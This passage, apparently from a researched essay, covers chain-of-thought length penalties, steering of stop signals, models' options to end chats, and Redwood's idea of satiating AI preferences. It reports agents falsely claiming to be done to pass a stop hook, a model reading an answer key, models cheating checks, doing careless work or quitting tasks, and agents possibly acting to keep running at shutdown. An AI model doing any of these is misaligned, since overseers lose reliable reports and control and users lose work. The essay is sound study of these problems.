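*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalties meant to shorten reasoning. A penalty on the whole answer cut reasoning length by more than 56% on average, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell by 3.9%. A fixed penalty for each step severely hurt performance on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. The paper's own method, which penalizes some steps more than others, cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens, about 25%, while accuracy stayed at 53.4%.

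He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the length penalty and sorted questions by how often the model had answered them correctly before training. The trained model thought for less time on questions of every difficulty. Its accuracy dropped slightly on the easiest questions and improved on many of those in between. On the hardest, which it had answered correctly at most a quarter of the time, accuracy barely changed or rose a little.

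The two papers mean different things by "hard", so this need not conflict with the damage on AIME. A model that almost always fails a question loses little by thinking less about it. A competition problem that a model solves half the time is also hard by ordinary standards, but the length of the model's thinking may matter there. He and colleagues found that, in models with no extra training, length mattered mostly on questions the models answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer.

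They then built a reward that adjusts to each question. It splits the model's attempts into a shorter and a longer half, then penalises length if the shorter half is more accurate and rewards length if the longer half is. With this reward, Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training, and accuracy on one competition set was up to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

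A length penalty can also fail to keep reasoning short. Under the simple formula, Qwen3-4B's reasoning first got shorter without losing accuracy, then began to grow again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer. The researchers conjecture that continued training damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. When they rewarded length instead, the later increases in length came with more repetition.

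### Redundant work and needed work

Much of a reasoning model's thinking comes after it has found the answer. *DyCon* (2026) used another language model to find the first step at which the correct answer appeared. The median was 33% of the way through the reasoning for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. According to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), models use 5 to 20 times more computation than they need on simple tasks, mainly because they check answers too often and explore too many alternatives.

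But a step that looks redundant afterwards may have been worth taking. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and a check would correct half of its mistakes. The check changes nothing in 90% of cases, yet it raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. Counting everything after the first correct answer as waste ignores that the model couldn't be sure the answer was correct.

A better test is to cut the thinking off at different points and ask for an answer each time. *SyncThink* (2026) did this and found that average accuracy stopped rising well before the model would have stopped thinking on its own. A few questions may still have needed more time, which an average might not show.

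How much thinking is needed also depends on how people use the answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of a single answer peaked at a medium length. But when many answers to each problem were sampled, thinking past that length still made the most common answer right more often, even as the other answers scattered more widely. Longer thinking is therefore more useful to someone who takes a majority vote than to someone who asks once.

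### Reading a signal and changing it

To find out whether a network controls stopping and intensity with one signal or two, researchers can look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Probing means training a simple formula to read a quantity from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds the results. If an activation is (3, 1) and the weights are (0.1, 0.2), the reading is 0.5. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding twice the weights to (3, 1) gives (3.2, 1.4), which raises the reading to 0.6. Researchers can also find a direction by averaging the activations for examples with some property and subtracting the average for examples without it, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

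A successful probe shows only that the information is present, because a network can compute something that has no effect on what it writes. Steering tests whether changing the signal changes the behaviour.

If stopping and effort shared a signal, steering along a direction found from one would also change the other. Because total length changes with the stopping point, a fair comparison would take the same stretch of thinking, say the first 500 tokens, and count how often the model checks a result with and without steering. It would be evidence of separate signals if steering made the model finish sooner without changing how often it checked, or changed how often it checked without changing its readiness to stop.

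### Progress through the reasoning

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a signal of how far a model is through its thinking. They labelled each thinking token with its relative position, so that the 200th token of 1,000 got 0.2, and trained a linear probe to predict this number. The probe worked well enough to be used for a progress bar. Its prediction often fell when the model began to check its work by another method.

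They then steered two models towards higher progress. One question asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. The unsteered model kept expressing doubt about its reasoning past 2,048 tokens, while the steered one reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens.

The next table shows how many MATH-500 problems the larger model (32 billion parameters) answered correctly under each of three token limits. The last column is the number it answered minus the number it got right.

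| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Wrong answers at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 154 | 278 | 2 |
| Strong steering | 100 | 201 | 284 | 12 |
| Instruction to be concise | 53 | 211 | 316 | 5 |
| Instruction and strong steering | 148 | 256 | 300 | 37 |

With a limit of 512 tokens, steering nearly triples the number of correct answers, largely because the model finishes in time. With 2,048, most of this gain disappears. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the extra correct answers came without a higher error rate. That is roughly true at the lowest limit but not at the highest, where adding strong steering to the instruction made the model answer 16 more problems but get 16 fewer right. The extra errors can't all come from problems it would otherwise have left unanswered, so the steering must also have cut thinking that the model needed.

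The seating example suggests a shared signal, because the steered model finished sooner and doubted itself less. But the researchers didn't compare equal stretches of thinking, and they steered the network's last layer, where a change acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. The steering may have made words such as "wait" less likely without altering any estimate of progress that the model uses.

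Evidence from earlier layers is mixed. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), steering certain layers one way made the thinking longer and words of reflection more likely, and steering them the opposite way reduced both. We would expect this if stopping and effort shared a signal. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes directions that seem to set the amount of thinking in advance. But steering along them changed the score of the end-of-thinking marker far more than the scores of other tokens, so they look more like a control for stopping alone.

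The strength of the steering matters too. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that mild steering towards or away from the end of thinking changed its length but moved accuracy by only about 1%. Stronger steering to prolong the thinking made the model loop, so it was much less able to stop but did no more useful work.

Editing a model's parameters is an alternative to steering. *ThinkEdit* (2025) traced overly short reasoning to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. Editing about 0.1% of the model's parameters to remove these heads' contribution raised accuracy by 2.43% overall and by 5.44% where the reasoning had been short, so the models had been leaving out work they needed to do.

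### Whether the answer is already right

A model that could tell when its answer was right could stop there without losing accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split models' thinking into parts that each ended in an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer was correct. The probe's confidence was mostly accurate, so about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct. It could also partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it.

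The researchers then ended a model's thinking as soon as the probe's confidence passed a threshold, which applies the good-enough rule to a single stretch of thinking.

| Stopping rule on MATH | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 88.6% | 0% |
| Probe at least 90% confident | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe at least 85% confident | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for a probe with an 80% threshold that used a similar number of tokens. The fixed rule cut more of the thinking that the model needed.

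The model evidently contains information about whether its answer is correct that it doesn't fully use to determine when to stop thinking. This is evidence against the idea that a single signal both rates the answer and ends the thinking.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) criticise the experiment for reading the signal without trying to change it. They also point out that the experiment limited thinking to 10,000 tokens. When they ran a similar model on the 2025 AIME problems, 56.7% of its attempts went past that limit, so the savings may not carry over to hard problems.

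Their own study uses a number puzzle. The model must combine numbers such as 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 to reach a target such as 425, and backtrack at dead ends. They trained a network of 3 million parameters on it, small enough to test signals throughout it. By the end of an attempt, a probe could rank a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

Steering towards correctness hardly helped. In the best results on 256 puzzles, it fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three or four correct ones, while steering every attention head fixed three and spoiled seven. Steering also changed how long the model worked and how often it backtracked, but not consistently. In this tiny model at least, a signal that predicts success doesn't control the effort that produces it, though the same may not be true of a network thousands of times larger.

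### Models that reason but can't stop

Developers sometimes prune a model, setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned models and tested them on MATH-500 problems that the unpruned versions had solved. When they raised the share of zeroed weights in a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

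At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts on MATH-500 already contained the correct answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens, but the model then repeated itself until it reached the 16,384-token limit. It often failed to reach a stopping point in its own reasoning, but it could still recognise one. When the researchers gave it the original model's reasoning, it assigned the end-of-thinking marker a probability above 90% where the original had stopped.

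This is fairly good evidence that a model can lose its ability to stop thinking without losing its ability to reason. It isn't conclusive, because the attempts that finished may have been on easier problems.

Nguyen and colleagues then had pruned models continue the same piece of reasoning many times and used the difference between continuations that finished and those that didn't as a steering direction. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights zeroed, steering raised average accuracy over two sets of maths problems and one of programming problems from 44.0% to 47.1%. On AIME, though, the model finished more often and got slightly fewer answers right.

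Forcing the model to stop thinking after a set number of tokens raised the same average to 45.7%. Stopping alone may account for roughly half of the improvement from steering, though differences this small are uncertain. Steering also reduced how often the model reconsidered its work, from 11.5 to 6.8 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500. Judged over equal lengths of text, steering therefore changed how the model works as well as when it stops. The model is prone to loops, however, so much of the lost reconsideration was probably repetition. The steering direction was only weakly aligned with one that other researchers had built to suppress reflection, so stopping and reflection are probably controlled in partly separate ways.

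### Ending a thought and accepting a shutdown

When a model ends its chain of thought, it moves on to its answer or, if it is an agent, to its next action. That action could be an attempt to keep running, so ending a thought doesn't mean accepting shutdown. An agent may end hundreds of thoughts in a single run without becoming more willing to obey an operator. None of these experiments included an order to shut down, and no published study appears to have tested whether a signal that ends a model's thinking also affects whether the same model obeys such an order.

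Ending a model's thinking from outside can be hard. *ThinkBrake* (2025) inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the model gives it almost as high a probability as the most likely alternative. But according to *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026), inserting the marker doesn't necessarily stop the reasoning.

Researchers could run a combined test on an open model. They could steer it towards ending its thoughts sooner, then give it the recorded tasks and stop requests that Biyani and colleagues used. They would also need to let it work uninterrupted and measure how much of each task it completed and when it reported being done. If a single signal controlled all these behaviours, the steered model would obey more stop requests, report being done sooner and leave more work unfinished.

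Shorter thinking could also change obedience by itself, for example if the model no longer checked who had sent the request. To rule this out, the researchers could compare the steered model with an unsteered one whose thinking they cut to the same length. They could then run the test in reverse, by finding a direction that separates obeying a stop request from ignoring it and adding it while the model solves maths problems. If the model obeyed stop requests more often but thought just as long and solved as many problems, its readiness to be stopped would be separate from its effort, at least in that model.

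## Letting models end a conversation or leave a task

An agent that quits early usually has to falsely claim it has finished, as Greenblatt's agents did to get past his stop hook. A developer could instead give a model an exit option, an approved way to leave without claiming success.

A model that leaves ends the run, whereas after a refusal the conversation stays open and the user can ask again. Leaving is also a self-stop, unlike a shutdown, which is usually an external stop.

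If a wish to end the run makes a model work less hard, giving it a way to leave might remove the cause of the poor work, but it might also let the model avoid hard work altogether.

### Anthropic's exit from abusive chats

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models end chats in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is for extreme cases in which a user persists with harmful requests or abuse. The model may end a chat only when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. It may not do so if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. The user can't add messages to an ended chat, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

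Anthropic gave Claude a way to exit mainly because Claude might have welfare, though the company considers this highly uncertain, and because an exit is a precaution with little downside. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it.

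*Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith's description of how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai. This feature doesn't help an agent leave a long coding job. It also seems hard to trigger. When a reporter tried to provoke a Claude model for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, it kept chatting.

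### How often models choose to leave

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied models choosing to leave a conversation, which they call bailing. They gave models three ways to do it.

| Way to leave | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The model can call a function at any time | The model may forget the tool in a long conversation |
| Set phrase | The model can write a particular word in its reply | The word can end up in the text that the user sees |
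| Question | After a reply, the researchers ask whether the model wants to leave | The answer can depend on which option comes first |

The researchers first had three small open models continue real conversations between people and chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. These figures are probably too high. Models left more often when another model had written the earlier replies, which may have inflated the rates by up to a factor of four. The researchers also found that when one model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose to leave when asked whether to leave, about 22% of those choices were mistakes. For example, after a user had asked for translations, the model might treat the question as more text to translate. Correcting for both problems lowers the estimated range to between 0.06% and 7%.

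The researchers then wrote a test of 1,630 prompts, about 90% of them harmful requests, and gave it to many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Changing the method changed both how often a model left and which prompts it left, and Ensign and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Models chose to leave without refusing in up to 13% of the real conversations. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, tended to make models refuse less but leave more. With some jailbreaks, two Qwen models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0–2% normally.

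These figures for the tool and the set phrase are estimates. The researchers measured refusing and leaving separately, then multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, the estimate is 25%, even if the model leaves only when it would otherwise have refused and the correct figure is zero. The error is small when a jailbreak makes refusals rare, so the jailbreak results are better evidence that refusing and leaving are separate behaviours.

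Ensign and colleagues didn't measure the quality of a model's answers when it complied but preferred to leave, which is the case that matters for effort. Their experiments also don't show that a model wanted the run to end. The researchers offered the model a switch to a new conversation with its memory cleared and told it that its choice wouldn't affect the present one, so it could accept because it wanted different work.

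A larger study, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers collected preferences from 56 models, partly by asking them to look back on conversations that ranged from clerical work to jailbreak attempts. This evidence supports the finding that models prefer some interactions to others, but not the claim that they work less hard in the ones they dislike.

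### What an exit could do to effort

A model that wants an interaction to end but can't leave has other ways to shorten it. It can hurry, give thin answers, or steer the user towards saying goodbye. Suppose a model cares only about ending its run in as few steps as possible. The full job takes 10 steps, a careless version takes 3 and leaving takes 1. These invented numbers give the following choices:

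| | No exit | Exit available |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts careless work | Careless work, 3 steps | Leaves, 1 step |
| The user always sends careless work back | Full job, 10 steps | Leaves, 1 step |

When the user can't tell careless work from good work, letting the model leave a task means it openly quits instead of giving a bad answer. The user still doesn't have the result, but knows that and can give the job to another agent. If the user checks the work well, letting the model leave only loses a job that it would have completed.

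Making the exit slower doesn't solve this. If leaving took 5 steps because the model had to write a handover note first, it would go back to careless work wherever that passed, and would still leave wherever it didn't. An exit replaces careless work only if it is quicker, and careless work is quicker than the full job, so any exit that removes the motive for carelessness also gives the model a quicker alternative to the full job. A model of this kind stays only if it has some other motive, such as caring about the result.

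Anthropic's conditions make leaving slow, which suits a feature meant for abusive conversations. The same conditions would do little to stop a coding agent from rushing its work, because finishing the task badly would usually be quicker than trying several times to redirect the conversation.

An exit could also affect models that don't use it. Ensign and colleagues warn that a model whose instructions mention an exit tool may conclude that it is supposed to leave, and bring the conversation to a natural end. They also mention the concern that the tool could make a model expect a distressing conversation.

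### Which parts of the argument researchers have tested

No published study appears to compare the quality of a model's work with and without the option to leave. Ensign and colleagues list the option's effect on performance as an open question. Other experiments provide evidence about separate steps of the argument.

**Models choose less work when the work is tedious.** *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a choice between a short version of a task and one twice as long, then had them do the one they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At equal output lengths, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This suggests that capable models might use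 an exit that carries no penalty to avoid dull work. But they may still do long, tedious tasks carefully when they aren't given a choice.

Anthropic measures preferences over tasks too, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Wang and colleagues note that these measurements cover only Claude models and five properties of a task: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) adds that Anthropic's welfare assessments also look at when models end conversations. Neither measurement shows how well a model does a task it would rather avoid.

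**Bad interactions can make a model's work worse.** Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model showed more signs of frustration and broke more rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Earlier work they cite found that repeated rejection also lowered Gemma's performance. "Frustration" here means a pattern in the model's outputs and internal activity, whether or not the model feels anything.

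Jhaveri and colleagues compare such states to discouragement in people, which draws effort away from goals they are unlikely to reach. If that is right, a single state could make a model more willing to leave and less willing to work. Letting the model leave would then limit the damage but not remove the state itself. Training might remove it. Fine-tuning Gemma on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even after the same history of rejections, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

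**Giving a model what it prefers doesn't reliably make it work harder.** Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve performance by using models' preferences as incentives, with no reliable effect. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence on a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences can apparently affect effort in some settings, though neither result concerns a preference for leaving.

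**Some models leave when the work goes badly.** In the study by Ensign and colleagues, Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. It said this would keep the user from relying on more wrong information. The researchers consider this a bad habit to reinforce because the user still needs an answer. It resembles giving up on a task, except that the model gives an honest excuse instead of falsely claiming success.

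A direct test would give a model the same tasks with and without the option to leave them. The comparison has to include the tasks the model leaves. Suppose that without the option it does 80 of 100 tasks properly and 20 carelessly, and that with the option it leaves those 20. Among the tasks it finishes, the share done properly rises from 80% to 100%, but the model has done the same 80 tasks properly and worked no harder on any of them.

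Experimenters could focus on tasks that a model would rather skip. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a way to identify them, by letting models choose between creative and tedious tasks or opt out. Opting out has a value of zero, so a model would rather skip any task with a negative value. If being able to leave removes a motive to hurry, a model that can leave but stays should do these tasks more carefully than a model that can't. To avoid counting only the tasks that the model finds easiest, the experimenters could grant a random selection of its requests to leave, and tell it so in advance.

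### Hungry dogs and cheap preferences

Offering an exit is one example of a broader policy of giving an AI what it wants when that is easy to do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider this even for preferences they didn't mean to create, such as a desire for high scores. The AI would receive most of what it wants regardless of how well it worked, as long as nobody caught it undermining human control, and might receive a small bonus for good performance.

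The essay compares such an AI to a dog. A hungry dog responds more strongly to food, so it may try harder to do what its trainer asks. But this works only while obeying looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or food has spilled nearby, the hungry dog is less helpful than a fed one. Similarly, an AI whose work is hard to check may be able to get its reward without doing the work properly.

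Satisfying an AI's preference for reward weakens its motive to cheat and its motive to work by the same factor. Suppose an AI wants a reward that ranges from 0 to 1, and an honest attempt at a hard task passes the check 30% of the time while cheating passes 80% of the time. The developer can give 1 for passing and 0 for failing, or guarantee 0.95 and add 0.05 for passing.

| What the AI does | Expected reward, paid only for passing | Expected reward, 0.95 guaranteed |
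|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 0.950 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.965 |
| Cheats | 0.80 | 0.990 |

The guarantee reduces what an AI gains by cheating instead of working honestly from 0.5 to 0.025. If the developer withholds the whole payment from an AI caught cheating, even a 3% chance of getting caught makes honesty the better choice. But the guarantee also reduces what the AI gains by making an honest attempt instead of giving up, from 0.3 to 0.015. An AI that also prefers to save tokens, and values those an attempt would use at 0.1, would make the attempt under ordinary payment but give up under the guarantee.

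A Redwood Research essay suggests that a desire for reward may be what keeps an AI going after its code has failed the tests ten times, and that without this desire it might stop early. Some people who commented on drafts couldn't see why satisfied AIs would be less useful, while others were almost certain they would be. The essay proposes measuring any loss of usefulness before deployment and correcting it with a little more training. However, that training might teach the AI to care about success so much that the guaranteed payment no longer satisfied it. The essay concedes that there may be a basic trade-off between this kind of safety and trying hard.

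Satisfying an AI's desire for reward could also improve its work. If the AI mostly wants to help, and its desire for reward causes most of its cheating, then satisfying that desire would leave it acting mainly on its wish to help. Developers might then drop the bonus too, so that the quality of the work no longer depended on how well they could check it. The essay includes no experiment that tests this, but its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 small payments, such as donations to charity, in two informal trials. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind and chose a payment in only one trial.

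### Satisfying a wish to stop

Redwood Research doesn't apply its argument to an AI that wants its run to end, so applying it here is an inference. A developer can easily satisfy that wish by ending the run, but doing so at the start means losing the work. Unlike a dog that has been fed, the agent can't work after it gets what it wants.

Offering shutdown as a reward for work avoids this by withholding shutdown until the work is done, but it has the same weakness when the developer can't see what the agent is doing. A developer could instead guarantee that the run will end at a fixed time, say after 50 steps, whatever the agent does. The agent would then have no reason to hurry, because careless work wouldn't end the run sooner. But the developer could no longer reward careful work with an early end. How hard the agent worked would depend on its other motives, and without any it might do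 nothing for all 50 steps.

The guarantee should therefore help most where checks are weak and the agent cares about the result. Where checks are reliable, the promise of an early end may get more work out of the agent. Neither the guarantee nor the promise would make much difference if length penalties have given models only a habit of wrapping up and not a wish to stop. A developer could try to tell the habit from the wish by telling some agents that their run will last exactly 50 steps and others that it will end when they report being done, then comparing how thoroughly the two groups work over the same early steps.
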